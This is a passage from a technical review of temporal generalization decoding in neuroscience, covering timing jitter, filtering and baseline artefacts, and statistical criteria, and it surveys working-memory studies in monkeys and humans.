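Vidaurre and colleagues also propose a remedy, temporally unconstrained decoding analysis (TUDA). It replaces the usual hundred or more decoders, one for each time point, with a small number whose timing can differ between trials. They first train ordinary decoders and group those that work at each other's time points. They then refine one decoder for each group and fix its weights. Finally, they estimate when each decoder is active on each trial with a hidden Markov model, which treats the trial as a series of switches between states.

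Vidaurre and colleagues applied TUDA to the MEG data from *Testing sensory evidence against mnemonic templates*, in which ten people watched a stream of gratings and pressed a button when one matched a remembered orientation. The original analysis had found that decoders transferred somewhat across time but scored lower than on the diagonal, which suggested a mixture of stable and dynamic coding. Vidaurre and colleagues argue for a simpler explanation, that a single pattern starts at different times on different trials.

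The best evidence for this comes from reaction times. In an example session, the decoders became active about a quarter of a second earlier when responses were fast than when they were slow. The decoders' timing also predicted reaction times in participants whose data had not been used to fit the prediction. TUDA did not use reaction times, so the variation in timing is probably real.

The improvement in decoding accuracy is weaker evidence, because TUDA uses the stimulus shown on a test trial to infer which decoder was active. Vidaurre and colleagues corrected for this with shuffled data. They also estimated the decoder weights assuming that all trials have the same timing, so the decoders may still contain some of the blur that TUDA is meant to remove. The results make jitter a serious alternative to a stable code in this experiment, but they don't show that it explains all of the transfer.

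The same question arises for *All spectral frequencies of neural activity reveal semantic representation*, which describes recordings from the human temporal lobe. Classifiers trained later in the trial worked over a wider range of times than those trained earlier, and the paper interprets this as a slowing of representational change. Timing jitter that accumulates over the trial would also widen the range. Aligning trials to the response instead of the stimulus is one way to distinguish the two explanations. If the late stages are tied to the response, this should narrow a range widened by jitter, but not one that reflects a lasting state.

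### Filters and baselines

Processing the data before decoding can create patterns that were not in the brain activity. EEG signals drift slowly, and researchers often remove the drift with a high-pass filter, which in effect subtracts a smoothed copy of the signal from the original.

A simple filter subtracts the average over a two-second window centred on each moment. Suppose the class averages differ by 2*s* for 500 milliseconds and are equal before and after. During the response, the filter subtracts 0.5*s*, a quarter of the difference, and leaves 1.5*s*. In the half second before the response and the half second after it, the original difference is zero, so subtracting 0.5*s* leaves −0.5*s*.

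If the noise stays the same, a decoder trained during the response has an AUC of 0.36 in the half second before the response begins. The filter alone produces this apparent reversal. A decoder trained in that earlier period would have an AUC of 0.64, which would wrongly suggest that the brain had predicted the picture.

Kessler, Enge and Skeide (2024), in *How EEG preprocessing shapes decoding performance*, processed recordings from 40 people in 2,592 different ways and measured decoding performance after each. Stronger high-pass filtering consistently improved decoding. But they warn that cutoffs above about 0.3 hertz introduce artefacts of opposite polarity before and after a response, and that filters which use later samples spread the signal to earlier times. Acunzo, Mackenzie and van Rossum, in *Systematic biases in early ERP and ERF components*, had already found that filtering of this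 kind can distort an early component of the EEG response called the C1.

Kessler and colleagues found that, with some processing methods, they could decode the condition from the baseline period, before the event of interest. This was more common with strong low-pass filtering, without baseline correction and, in some experiments, with the highest high-pass cutoff. In most experiments, it was also more common when they removed drift by subtracting a straight line from each trial. They recommend always decoding the baseline period and showing the result. They trained and tested their decoders at the same moment, so the false reversal in the example above follows from how filters work, not from their data. Researchers who find a reversal can repeat the analysis with a much lower high-pass cutoff to check whether the reversal is still there.

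High-pass filtering and baseline correction both deal with drift, and some researchers disagree about whether filtering should replace baseline correction. *On high-pass filter artifacts (they’re real) and baseline correction* argues that it should not. But baseline correction can also mislead, because it subtracts the average activity before the stimulus from the whole trial. If the two classes already differ by a pattern *B* in that period, perhaps because one stimulus helps to predict the next, the correction adds −*B* to the difference between them at every later moment. A decoder trained on this constant difference at one of these moments can use it at the others, so it looks like a stable code.

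Using the AUC doesn't help here, as it does with a drift common to both classes, because this shift differs between them.

Eye movements can also be mistaken for a neural code. In one experiment that Kessler and colleagues analysed, participants searched for a target that could appear on the left or right. Removing eye-movement signals made the target's side harder to decode, especially for a neural network that used the whole trial. If people keep looking towards a remembered location, the signal from their eyes could produce a square of high scores in the matrix.

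### When to call a code dynamic

Many published matrices show only the cells that are significantly above chance, which can make a partly stable code look entirely dynamic. In the earlier code that is both stable and dynamic, half of the squared signal is in a fixed direction. If the class averages are only 0.4*s* apart, the predicted AUC for this code is 0.61 on the diagonal and 0.56 everywhere else.

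With 100 test trials per class, the AUC of a decoder at chance has a standard error of about 0.04, so a score must exceed about 0.57 to be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. Only the diagonal exceeds this threshold, and the figure looks like a chain of separate patterns. With the same code but 400 test trials per class, the threshold falls to about 0.53 and the whole square is significant.

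The stricter rule introduced earlier avoids this mistake. It counts a pair of times as dynamic only if the score from training at one time and testing at the other is significantly below both diagonal scores, whether or not it is above chance.

A matrix has thousands of cells, so researchers usually combine this rule with a cluster permutation test. For each cell, they calculate a test statistic that measures how consistently the off-diagonal score falls below the diagonal score across participants. They group neighbouring cells with large statistics into clusters and add up the statistics in each cluster. Then they flip the sign of every score difference for a random subset of participants, form the clusters again, and record the largest cluster total. They repeat this thousands of times. A cluster in the real data is significant if its total is greater than 95% of the recorded totals.

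Researchers do this once for each of the two diagonal scores and keep only the cells that pass both times. The result applies to a cluster as a whole, and Kessler and colleagues caution that the test can't establish exactly when a cluster begins or ends. The edges of a significant region therefore don't show exactly when a code changed.

This rule is stricter than a comparison with chance, but it can still classify a pair of times as dynamic when the coding direction is constant. In the two-neuron example, where only the noise correlation changed, the score across times was 0.84 and both diagonal scores were 0.96. With enough data, the rule would classify that pair as dynamic.

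A claim that nothing transfers between two moments needs more support than a score that isn't significantly above chance, because that score may just be imprecise. A Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another, can provide evidence for chance performance as well as against it.

Suppose one study finds an off-diagonal AUC of 0.54 with a standard error of 0.04, and another finds 0.51 with a standard error of 0.01. Both are one standard error above chance, and neither is significant. Assume that a real effect would shift the AUC away from 0.5 by an amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05. The first result is 1.2 times as likely under chance as under a real effect, which is almost no evidence either way. The second is 3.2 times as likely under chance, which is modest evidence that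 the decoder doesn't transfer. These ratios depend on the assumed size of a real effect, so a paper should state that assumption.

### Checks for a published matrix

- Look at the actual scores in all cells, not only the significant ones, and compare each off-diagonal score with both diagonal scores.
- Check whether the scores are close to their maximum, where even a large rotation may be invisible.
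- See whether anything is decodable before the stimulus. If so, suspect the filter, the baseline or the order of the trials.
- If there is a patch below chance, find the high-pass cutoff and see whether the authors tried a lower one.
- If the diagonal band widens over the trial, look for an analysis of timing on single trials or one aligned to the response.
- If the authors compare decoder weights, check that they converted them into activity patterns and measured how much these differ between separate trials from the same moment.
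- If they conclude that a decoder doesn't transfer at all, look for a Bayes factor or a narrow confidence interval around chance.

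## Recordings from neurons: working memory and perception in animals

Researchers have long disagreed about how the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, holds a memory for a few seconds. One side expects a stable code and the other a dynamic one, so temporal generalization looks well suited to the question.

Some researchers think that sustained firing maintains the memory. According to *Intrinsic neuronal dynamics predict distinct functional roles during working memory*, neurons might keep firing after a stimulus disappears because of their own cellular properties or because neurons that prefer the same stimulus excite one another. Neurons with sustained firing do exist, and Panichello, Jonikaitis and colleagues (2024) trace the evidence back to the 1970s in *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory*.

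Proponents of dynamic coding reply that few neurons fire persistently through a whole delay. Cavanagh, Towers and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling persistent and dynamic hypotheses of working memory coding in prefrontal cortex*, describe most prefrontal neurons as selective only briefly, with different starting times and durations. In one dynamic account, the memory is a reproducible sequence of activity patterns. In another account, it is stored in temporary changes to the synapses, the connections between neurons, so it could outlast a pause in firing.

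If neurons simply keep firing, the matrix should contain a large square of high scores that begins soon after the stimulus. But such a square would not prove that firing maintains the memory. Cavanagh and colleagues point out that if altered synapses hold the memory, the network's background firing should also carry a steady trace of it.

### Codes that change after a cue

Meyers and colleagues found early evidence for the dynamic view in their study with cat and dog pictures. To make their decoders rely on the category rather than the look of particular animals, they trained each decoder on pictures derived from two cat and two dog prototypes and tested it on pictures derived from the third cat and the third dog. They averaged the results over all nine ways of choosing the test pair. They drew populations of 256 neurons from 283 in the inferior temporal cortex and 332 in the prefrontal cortex.

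In both areas, decoders worked best when tested at the time point they were trained on. In the prefrontal cortex, they hardly transferred to other time points. In the inferior temporal cortex, they transferred somewhat between the periods when the first and second pictures were on the screen, though this may reflect visual similarities between the pictures.

Poor transfer could also arise if the same neurons carried the category throughout but their firing rates adapted. To check, Meyers and colleagues removed the 64 neurons that were most informative at one time and decoded from the remaining 192 at another. If a fixed group carried the category, removing these neurons should have hurt decoding throughout the trial. It hurt decoding only near the time used to choose them, so different neurons must have carried most of the information at different times. At almost every moment, decoding from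 the best 16 neurons was nearly as accurate as decoding from all 256.

The evidence is weaker for the delay, when there was less signal. Prefrontal decoders that could use appearance as well as category labelled 66.7% of trials correctly in the delay, compared with about 82% while the picture was on the screen. If half of the squared signal in the delay lay in a fixed direction, as in the earlier example of a code that is both stable and dynamic, a decoder trained at one time in the delay would still get about 59% right at other times in the delay, assuming simple noise. An effect that small is easy to overlook. Removing neurons might not reveal this stable part either, because a weak signal spread over many neurons would survive the loss of 64 of them.

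*Dynamic Coding for Cognitive Control in Prefrontal Cortex*, by Stokes, Kusunoki and colleagues (2013), tracked the code on a finer time scale, in 50-millisecond windows. Two monkeys had learned to associate each of three cue pictures with a target picture. On each trial they saw a cue, then up to three other pictures with delays in between, and finally the target. They earned a reward for looking towards the target's location after it disappeared. The analysis used 627 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex.

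A decoder trained between 100 and 150 milliseconds after cue onset could distinguish the three cues until about 200 milliseconds, when its accuracy fell to chance. The neurons still carried information about the cue, since the accuracy of decoders trained and tested at the same time peaked at around 230 milliseconds and stayed fairly level afterwards. Decoders trained between 400 and 450 milliseconds continued to work into the delay. The population's code thus took several forms in less than half a second and then stabilized, although the average firing rate had by then returned to roughly its pre-cue level.

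Decoders trained on activity from the delay performed at chance when the target appeared. They should have worked if the monkeys had used the delay to call up the picture they were waiting for. So the memory was neither a lingering response to the cue nor an early copy of the response to the target. Stokes and colleagues suggest that the cue briefly alters the synapses, so that the same picture later drives the network towards "target" or "not the target" depending on the cue.

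### Stable geometry in a simpler task

Both tasks required the monkeys to convert what they saw into a category or an associated picture, and this step might explain why the code changed. Spaak and colleagues therefore chose a task with almost no such step. A spot appears and disappears, the monkey waits, and then it looks at where the spot had been.

The analysis covered three versions of a memory task, all with recordings from the lateral prefrontal cortex. In the first, with 698 neurons, two monkeys remembered one of four locations for a fixed three seconds. In the second, with 139 neurons, two other monkeys remembered one of eight locations for a delay that varied unpredictably between half a second and about eight seconds. In the third, with 101 neurons, the same two monkeys as in the second remembered one of five locations while also watching for a colour change elsewhere on the screen.

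In all three versions the code changed during and just after the cue, even by the strict rule described earlier. It then became stable, about a second after cue onset in the first version and after 0.8 seconds in the second. In the first version it changed again when the monkeys moved their eyes.

Spaak and colleagues identified two reasons why the code changed. Neurons became active at different times, in an order that was similar in separate halves of the trials. Some neurons also changed which location they preferred, including 83 of the 324 selective neurons in the first version. Within the delay itself, only 10 of 189 did so, about as many as expected by chance. When the researchers simulated the population with each neuron's preference fixed, the code still changed over time, but less.

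The activity pattern for a given location therefore differed between the cue and the delay, but the relations among the eight locations in the second version hardly changed. For each of the 28 pairs of locations, Spaak and colleagues measured the distance between the average responses to the two locations, once shortly after cue onset and once in the delay. The two sets of distances had a correlation of 0.91.

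A fixed decoder can fail even when all of these distances stay the same. Suppose the average responses to four locations form a square, and only neurons 1 and 2 distinguish between the locations during the cue. During the delay, only neurons 3 and 4 distinguish between them, and the average responses form an identical square. A decoder trained during the cue has no weights on neurons 3 and 4, so its accuracy falls to chance. Alternatively, neurons 1 and 2 might still distinguish between the locations during the delay, but with the square rotated by 180 degrees. The distances again stay the same, but the decoder mistakes each location for the one diagonally opposite.

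Ordinary spatial tuning can also produce a high correlation between distances. Neurons that prefer one location usually respond somewhat to its neighbours, so the population's responses to neighbouring locations are close together and those to opposite locations are far apart. Two populations with this kind of tuning would have similar distances between responses even if they had no neurons in common. The correlation of 0.91 is good evidence that the spatial arrangement survived, but it does not show whether another brain area could read the memory with fixed weights.

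Murray and colleagues (2017) looked for a stable subspace in the activity. As Cavanagh and colleagues describe the method, Murray's group averaged each neuron's activity over the delay, separately for each remembered stimulus, and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these averages differed most. These directions form a stable subspace if activity at other times, projected onto them, separates the stimuli in the same way. Murray and colleagues could decode the location from this subspace even during the cue. They concluded that the stable format was present from the beginning, along with a temporary pattern at right angles to it.

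If they are right, the matrix should be asymmetric. A decoder trained in the delay has weights only in the stable subspace, so it should do as well during the cue as in the delay. A decoder trained during the cue also has weights on the temporary pattern, so it should do worse in the delay. For example, if the stable part separates two locations by two standard deviations of the noise and the temporary part separates them by three times as much, the delay decoder has an AUC of 0.92 at both times, but the cue decoder has an AUC of only 0.67 in the delay. The correlations that Spaak and colleagues used can't show this asymmetry, because a correlation between two times is the same in either order.

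The memory may also start out in a changing format because the most effective way of loading a stimulus into memory produces one. *Optimal information loading into working memory explains dynamic coding* derives dynamic coding from this principle and reports that recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys confirmed a key prediction of the theory.

### What a distractor changes

A code that is stable while the screen is blank may still change when something new appears. Parthasarathy and colleagues trained two monkeys to remember which of seven locations had contained a red square. One second into the delay, a green square appeared somewhere else for 300 milliseconds, and the monkeys had to ignore it and remember the red square's location for another second.

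Decoders using 256 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex identified the red square's location on 70% of trials before the distractor and 71% after it (chance is 14%). But decoders trained on activity from before the distractor did significantly worse on activity from after it, and vice versa. The group had reported this change, which it calls "code-morphing", in an earlier study. The monkeys still looked to the right place on most trials, so it is unclear how the areas that control eye movements could read a memory whose format had changed.

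Part of the format may not have changed. Parthasarathy and colleagues searched for a subspace in which the responses before and after the distractor were as close as possible. They penalized losing information about the location, because otherwise the best solution would be a subspace in which the responses to all locations were the same. Within the subspace they found, decoding accuracy was 68% before the distractor and 70% after it, and decoders trained on one side of the distractor worked about as well on the other.

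An algorithm that looks for stability might find some in any data, so the researchers shuffled the locations after the distractor relative to those before it. The algorithm then found no subspace that held much information. They fitted the real subspace only to the last half second of each delay, yet it was also stable during the distractor and just after it. A subspace fitted to four of the locations also worked for the other three. The real subspace was not stable during the red square or for half a second afterwards, which again suggests that the memory takes time to settle into its lasting format.

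Parthasarathy and colleagues could also find a stable subspace using only neurons whose preferences differed before and after the distractor. They therefore argue that the subspace does not simply consist of the activity of a few neurons that ignore the distractor. Changes in single neurons can cancel out when a brain area sums their activity with suitable weights.

It is less clear that the brain reads the memory from this subspace. When the monkeys made errors, decoding accuracy fell in the subspace, but it fell about as much when decoders used all the activity. The stability is also not quite certain, since accuracy dropped slightly across the distractor, and the p-values of 0.17 and 0.08 neither establish a real drop nor rule one out.

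Tang and colleagues (2020) identified two nearly independent subspaces in the same area. One held the remembered location from the first delay until the end of the second. The other carried preparation for the eye movement and became informative only in the second delay. Some of the change after a distractor may therefore come from adding a motor plan to a memory that keeps its format.

### Reversed and rotated codes

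In an experiment by Cavanagh and colleagues, two monkeys had to remember a location, and a separate cue indicated how large a reward they would get for looking there. Each cue lasted half a second, followed by a one-second delay. The location cue came first on some trials and the reward cue came first on others. The researchers recorded 694 neurons in four regions of the prefrontal cortex, but only the ventrolateral region, where they recorded 139 neurons, carried information about the location throughout the delays.

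They suspected that a neuron's activity at rest might predict how stable its code would be. They measured how quickly each neuron's firing became unrelated to its earlier firing while the monkey looked at the centre of the screen, and divided the ventrolateral neurons into slow and fast halves. Both halves carried the location about equally well while its cue was visible, but only the slow half had a stable code during the delay that followed. *Static and dynamic coding in distinct cell types during associative learning* also relates the stability of prefrontal codes to cell type, and treats stable and dynamic coding as the ends of a continuum.

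The slow neurons' stable code was the reverse of their code during the cue. Neurons that had fired more for one location than for another during the cue generally fired less for it afterward, and the differences in firing between locations had a significant negative correlation across the two periods.

Such a reversal is easy to miss in the raw firing rates. Suppose one neuron fires 32 spikes a second for left and 28 for right during the cue, and another fires 8 for left and 12 for right. During the delay, the first fires 28 for left and 32 for right, and the second fires 12 for left and 8 for right. Both preferences have flipped, but the first neuron is still much more active than the second for either location, so the population's activity looks much the same. Cavanagh and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between activity during the cue and the delay, but it became negative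 when they subtracted each neuron's average across locations.

This result conflicts with Murray and colleagues' finding that the stable format was already present during the cue. When Cavanagh and colleagues applied the same subspace method to their slow neurons, the locations were separate during the cue but in the opposite arrangement. However, the tasks differed, and half of 139 neurons from one region is a small sample, so both results may be right for the neurons in each study.

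Correlated noise, which can push scores below chance without any reversal, is an unlikely explanation here because the researchers pooled neurons from different sessions. A simpler explanation would be an after-effect, in which the neurons that respond most to a stimulus fire below their usual rate once it ends. In *Flexible neural population dynamics govern the speed and stability of sensory encoding* (2024), Horrocks, Rodrigues and Saleem observed brief dips of this kind in the visual cortex of mice. But the reversed code in the monkeys lasted through the one-second delay and while the reward cue was on screen, which is long for an after-effect.

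A reversal is one extreme of a process that can also produce a rotation. Suppose that some neurons keep their preference between the cue and the delay while others swap it, and that the strength of each preference stays the same. If the swapping neurons contribute a share *q* of the squared length of the coding direction, the cosine of the angle between the two coding directions is

cos *θ* = 1 − 2*q*.

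When swapping neurons contribute a quarter of the squared signal, the cosine between the two directions is 0.5 and a decoder still transfers fairly well. When they contribute half, the directions are at right angles and the decoder falls to chance. The decoder scores below chance only if they contribute more than half.

Orthogonal sensory and memory formats would protect a memory from new input. If an area reads the memory with weights along the memory direction, a new stimulus that moves the activity along the sensory direction doesn't affect the result. Stokes and colleagues found a similar arrangement, in which the pattern that distinguished the cues during the delay was orthogonal to the patterns for both the cue and the target when they were on the screen. A complete reversal would not protect the memory, because a new location would move the activity along the same line as the remembered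 one.

In the experiment by Cavanagh and colleagues, the second cue was about reward, but it still disrupted the format of the location memory. Soon after this cue, decoders extracted less information about location, and decoders trained on the first delay did not lastingly transfer to the second. Many neurons that had encoded location now encoded reward size. Of the neurons selective for location during its cue, only 18% were selective for location alone by the end of the second delay.

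The format also depended on the order of the cues. Just before the eye movement, the monkeys had the same two pieces of information and were preparing the same response in both orders. Yet decoders trained on trials where the location came first failed in this period on trials where it came second. A brain area reading the location from these neurons would need different weights for the two orders.

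### Perception and movement

Stable codes also appear when the animal does not have to remember anything that has disappeared. The review *Beyond the brain-computer interface* describes recordings from macaques during a spatial attention task. In the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area, decoders of the attended location trained at any one moment also worked at other moments.

How soon a neural code becomes stable can depend on what the animal is doing. Horrocks and colleagues recorded 1,583 units, most of them probably single neurons, in the primary visual cortex of five mice. The mice stood or ran on a wheel while fields of dots moved at one of six speeds for one second at a time.

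When a mouse stood still, neurons typically responded with a burst, then fired less, and only later reached a steady rate. The accuracy of a linear decoder of the dots' speed similarly rose, dipped at about 200 milliseconds and then gradually recovered. When the mouse ran, firing rates went more directly to their steady level, and decoding accuracy rose quickly and stayed high. Among neurons tuned to speed in both states, tuning began after a median of 100 milliseconds during running and 180 milliseconds during standing, and it lasted about twice as long during running.

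Accuracy that stays level does not alone imply a stable code, but Horrocks and colleagues also traced the path of the population's activity. They found that running made the activity move more directly from baseline to the state that encoded the stimulus, and they conclude that encoding becomes faster and more stable during running. Combining running and standing trials in one matrix would mix two different time courses and could make the early part of the code look more variable than it is in a running mouse.

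The correlations between neurons also settled faster during running. This could complicate a comparison between decoders, since their weights can rotate when only the noise correlations change. Horrocks and colleagues avoided this problem when decoding speed by using a decoder that treats neurons as independent.

### Neurons recorded on different days

Meyers, Spaak, Cavanagh and their colleagues all pooled neurons recorded in separate sessions. Pooling preserves each neuron's average activity at each moment, so it can reveal a coding direction that changes at the same time on every trial. It cannot show whether the memory briefly disappears from all the neurons at once on a particular trial.

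Panichello and colleagues looked for such lapses with Neuropixels, thin silicon probes that record from hundreds of neurons at once. Over 25 sessions with three monkeys, they recorded an average of 329 units at a time from the lateral prefrontal cortex. The monkeys saw a spot at one of eight locations for 50 milliseconds and had to remember its location for about a second and a half.

For each trial, Panichello and colleagues trained classifiers on the other trials to distinguish the remembered location from the opposite one. Average accuracy was above chance throughout the delay, with session averages between 59% and 89%. They also tracked the classifier's confidence, the probability it assigned to the correct location, within single trials. Confidence stayed high for a while, dropped abruptly to chance and then recovered, often several times in a trial. They called the periods of high confidence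 "On" states and the lapses "Off" states. On states lasted 192 milliseconds on average, and Off states lasted 146 milliseconds.

To test whether the apparent lapses in memory were only classifier noise, Panichello and colleagues used half of the neurons to identify the states and examined the other half. The remembered location explained 8.2% of the variance in these other neurons' firing during On states but only 0.7% during Off states, so the lapses were shared across the local population. Classifiers trained on Off states did not reliably decode the location from other Off states, so the memory had not switched to a second format, at least not one that a classifier could find. The state at the moment when the monkeys could respond also predicted how well and how quickly they did so.

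Pooling neurons from different sessions would have hidden these lapses. The neurons were On for about 45% of the classified time, as calculated from the average number and length of the states. In an artificial population of 256 neurons, each from a different session, the lapses would come at different times, so about 115 neurons would be On at any moment and the population as a whole would never seem to lose the memory.

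An ordinary temporal generalization matrix would not show the lapses even with simultaneous recordings, because it averages over trials. If On states always use the same pattern but their timing varies between trials, the lapses weaken the average signal about equally at every moment. The matrix then contains a uniform square with somewhat lower scores, as it would for a weaker but uninterrupted memory.

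If spiking stops carrying the memory several times during a delay, something else has to preserve it. Panichello and colleagues looked for pairs of neurons in which one tended to fire within 10 milliseconds of the other, which suggests a connection between them. The pairs that did this varied with the remembered location, even during Off states. This fits the synaptic account, although timing between spikes is only indirect evidence about synapses.

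*Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance* describes a newer version of the persistent activity theory, in which individual neurons can pause at different times during the delay while the network as a whole remains active on every trial. It notes that this had not yet been confirmed experimentally in the prefrontal cortex. Lapses in firing shared by hundreds of neighbouring neurons count against the theory if that local population has to hold the memory alone. They are easier to reconcile with the theory if neurons beyond the probe's reach remain active during the lapses. Testing this would require simultaneous recordings from several sites.

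## EEG, MEG and fMRI: sequences, sustained states and reversals in humans

Few people have electrodes implanted in their brains, so human studies usually measure signals from outside the head. EEG records voltages on the scalp and MEG records magnetic fields around the head, both with millisecond precision. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which show where activity occurs to within a few millimetres but lag behind it by seconds. The clearest early demonstration of temporal generalization in people came from MEG recordings, in which two kinds of surprise produced opposite generalization matrices.

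### Unexpected sounds and unexpected sequences

King, Gramfort and colleagues (2014), in *Two Distinct Dynamic Modes Subtend the Detection of Unexpected Sounds*, played sequences of five sounds to nine people. Either all five sounds were the same or the fifth was different. In some blocks 80% of the sequences had five identical sounds, and in others 80% ended with a different one. A fifth sound that broke the pattern set by the first four was a local violation, and a sequence of the kind that was rare in its block was a global violation. Five identical sounds were therefore a global violation in blocks where most sequences ended with a different sound. King and colleagues gave both kinds of sequence equal weight, so a decoder of global violations could not rely on the sounds themselves.

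They made a prediction for each kind. Many researchers think that the mismatch negativity, the brain's early response to an odd sound, is an error signal that passes through a series of areas. Such a signal should produce a diagonal band. Many also link a later response, the P300, to the updating of working memory, which should produce a square.

The results largely matched. For local violations, the AUC peaked at 0.70 about 120 milliseconds after the start of the fifth sound, and decoding remained possible until about 450 milliseconds, but the average decoder worked for only about 100 milliseconds. For global violations, decoding was possible from about 125 milliseconds until the recording ended at 700 milliseconds, and most decoders worked at most of these times. Decoders trained before 350 milliseconds did slightly but significantly worse when tested at times other than the one they were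 trained on, so part of the early response was still changing.

Both matrices came from the same people, sensors and filters, so the recording method alone can't easily explain the contrast. Variable timing is also unlikely to explain the square. By the formula given earlier, a chain of brief stages would need timing with a standard deviation of about 540 milliseconds, longer than the stable period itself, to produce a cosine of 0.9 between coding directions 350 milliseconds apart. Even a cosine of 0.7 would require about 290 milliseconds. King and colleagues could not tell whether the lasting activity was the content of working memory or a temporary process of updating it.

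### When the decoder gets it backwards

The matrix for local violations also contained a reversal. A decoder trained at 114 milliseconds had an AUC of 0.71 at that time but 0.34 at 200 milliseconds, when it tended to rank ordinary sounds as more deviant than deviant ones.

King and colleagues argue that the reversal was only partial. If a single pattern had changed sign, the diagonal score would have fallen to chance during the change, as it does with the single oscillating generator, but it stayed above chance throughout. The reversed decoding was also weaker than the original. If the signal was equally strong at both times and the noise was simple, the two scores imply an angle of about 138 degrees between the coding directions, compared with 180 degrees for a complete reversal.

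MEG sensors share noise, which can push a decoder below chance without any reversal, as in the two-neuron example. But King and colleagues note that electrodes inside the brain typically show a similar reversal in the primary auditory cortex. They suggest that the brain might inhibit an area it had just activated, or that the current in that area might change direction, for example because signals arrive first from lower areas and later from higher ones. Either would flip the magnetic field, so MEG can't distinguish them.

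*High temporal resolution decoding of object position and category* (Carlson, Hogendoorn and colleagues, 2011) used MEG to decode where images appeared in people's visual field. According to King and Dehaene, decoders trained on responses to an image's appearance scored below chance when the image disappeared. If there were only two locations, left and right, such a decoder would tend to label an image disappearing from the left as one on the right.

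The below-chance scores could come from the disappearance of the image, which is itself a visual event with the opposite change in brightness and might drive currents in the opposite direction through the same patch of cortex. They could also come from an after-effect, like the dips in firing that Horrocks and colleagues observed in mice, or from high-pass filtering.

Experimenters could lower the filter's cutoff and also vary how long the image stays on. An after-effect would probably grow with longer viewing, while a response to the image disappearing should depend less on viewing time. King and Dehaene list the cause of such reversals among the field's open questions.

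### Memory in the visual cortex

In *Neural population dynamics of human working memory*, Li and Curtis (2022) used fMRI with a task much like those given to monkeys. A dot appeared for half a second at one of 32 positions around a circle, and after 12 seconds the participants looked at where it had been. Li and Curtis used activity in eight visual and parietal areas to decode the dot's direction from the centre of the screen.

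In all eight areas, decoders trained at one time in the delay also worked at other times, but in seven of them, some off-diagonal scores were lower than both matching diagonal scores. The code was therefore partly stable and partly dynamic, as in the earlier example with a fixed and a changing component. It changed most in the primary visual cortex (V1) and least in V3AB, a higher visual area.

Li and Curtis could also see why the V1 code changed. They had measured which part of the visual field each voxel (a small block of brain tissue) responds to, so they could draw the activity as a map of the visual field. At first V1 was active at the dot's location. After about 4.5 seconds the activity there declined and spread towards the centre of gaze, and by the end of the delay it formed a streak that was strongest at the centre and pointed towards the remembered location. A decoder trained on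 early activity gives weight to voxels that respond far from the centre, so it misses much of the later signal. In V3AB the peak of activity stayed at the dot's location.

They interpret the streak as the visual input being converted into a more abstract format suited to the task. V1's direction tuning also widened during the delay until it was as broad as V3AB's, which may mean V1 was receiving feedback from higher areas.

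Blood signals respond slowly, so the later activity might have been a fading response to the dot. To check, Li and Curtis had six participants do a task at the centre of the screen while a flickering target they could ignore stayed on throughout the delay. The target's location was decodable only early in the delay, and the code did not change. The late signal in the main experiment therefore depended on remembering the location.

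The slow signal also limits what fMRI can reveal about timing. Suppose a brief burst of neural activity produces a blood response shaped like a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. If the brain runs through a chain of brief patterns at right angles to each other, the blur has the same effect as variable timing. The cosine between the measured coding directions is about 0.94 for moments one second apart, 0.78 for two seconds and 0.02 for eight. A sequence of 100-millisecond stages would therefore look stable over a second, but fMRI can detect changes between the beginning and end of a 12-second delay.

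### How much does a distractor change the code?

Degutis and colleagues reanalysed fMRI data from Rademaker and colleagues (2019). Participants remembered the orientation of a grating while the screen stayed blank or showed either visual noise or another grating. Decoders of the remembered orientation transferred imperfectly over time in several visual areas, and Degutis and colleagues concluded that the code was dynamic. The paper's reviewers questioned how much the code had changed.

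One reviewer noted that most of the change came at the start and end of the delay, when people were taking in the grating or preparing to report it. Degutis and colleagues agreed that the memory was stable between those periods in most areas. They saw a possible exception in V1 when the screen showed noise, but the low scores there lay mainly on one side of the diagonal. They attributed this asymmetry to small numerical differences. A rotation of the code weakens transfer in both directions, so the one-sided result may be near the limit of what the data could detect.

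Another reviewer suggested that the memory signal might simply have become noisier. Degutis and colleagues tested this with three simulations, two of them based on real V1 data, that varied the noise but kept the code the same. None produced a dynamic cluster, which is what the geometry described earlier predicts when only signal strength changes.

The reviewer also questioned the size of the change. Degutis and colleagues had found the plane in which orientations differed most at each time, and measured the angles between these planes. The reviewer noted that the angles were below 8 degrees between planes from different times, and about 7 degrees between the planes for the remembered grating and the distractor. Degutis and colleagues replied that they had already subtracted the angle that noise alone produces.

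Subtracting the noise baseline from the measured angle makes the true rotation look smaller than it is. For single directions, noise multiplies the true cosine by a constant. Suppose two estimates of the same direction are 30 degrees apart because of noise, and estimates from different times are 37 degrees apart. Subtraction gives 7 degrees, but the true angle is about 23 degrees, since cos 37° / cos 30° = 0.92. With a baseline of 60 degrees and a measured angle of 67, subtraction again gives 7 degrees, but the true angle is about 39. The same problem arises for planes, though the calculation is more complicated. Even so, a cosine of 0.92 or 0.78 leaves most of the code in common, so the reviewer was right that the formats overlapped heavily.

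Degutis and colleagues softened their claims, writing that the memory code "did not fully generalize" over time. They also analysed a second experiment, in which the distractors had made people's reports less accurate. The formats of the memory and the distracting grating overlapped more in this experiment than in the first. This fits the idea that separate formats protect a memory, but both experiments had too few participants to test whether people whose formats overlapped less remembered better.

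### Short and long delays

EEG can follow the first second of a memory more closely. Weng, Borst and Akyürek (2026), in *Sustained alpha oscillations serve attentional prioritization in working memory, not maintenance*, asked 28 people to remember the orientations of two gratings. The participants knew which one the experimenters would test first. The delay before the test lasted one second in some blocks and three seconds in others. Weng and colleagues decoded the orientations from the voltage at 17 electrodes and from the power of alpha waves (8 to 12 hertz).

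They made matrices for the grating tested first. With the short delay, the scores formed a diagonal band for both voltage and alpha power. With the long delay, the matrices began the same way, but decoders trained on later data worked over a much wider range of times. For alpha power, this change came about a second after the second grating appeared, and for voltage it came roughly halfway through the delay. Spaak and colleagues had found that the code in monkey prefrontal cortex also settled about a second after the cue.

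The short delay may have ended before the stable code could appear, so the results don't show that people store a memory differently when they need it for only a second.

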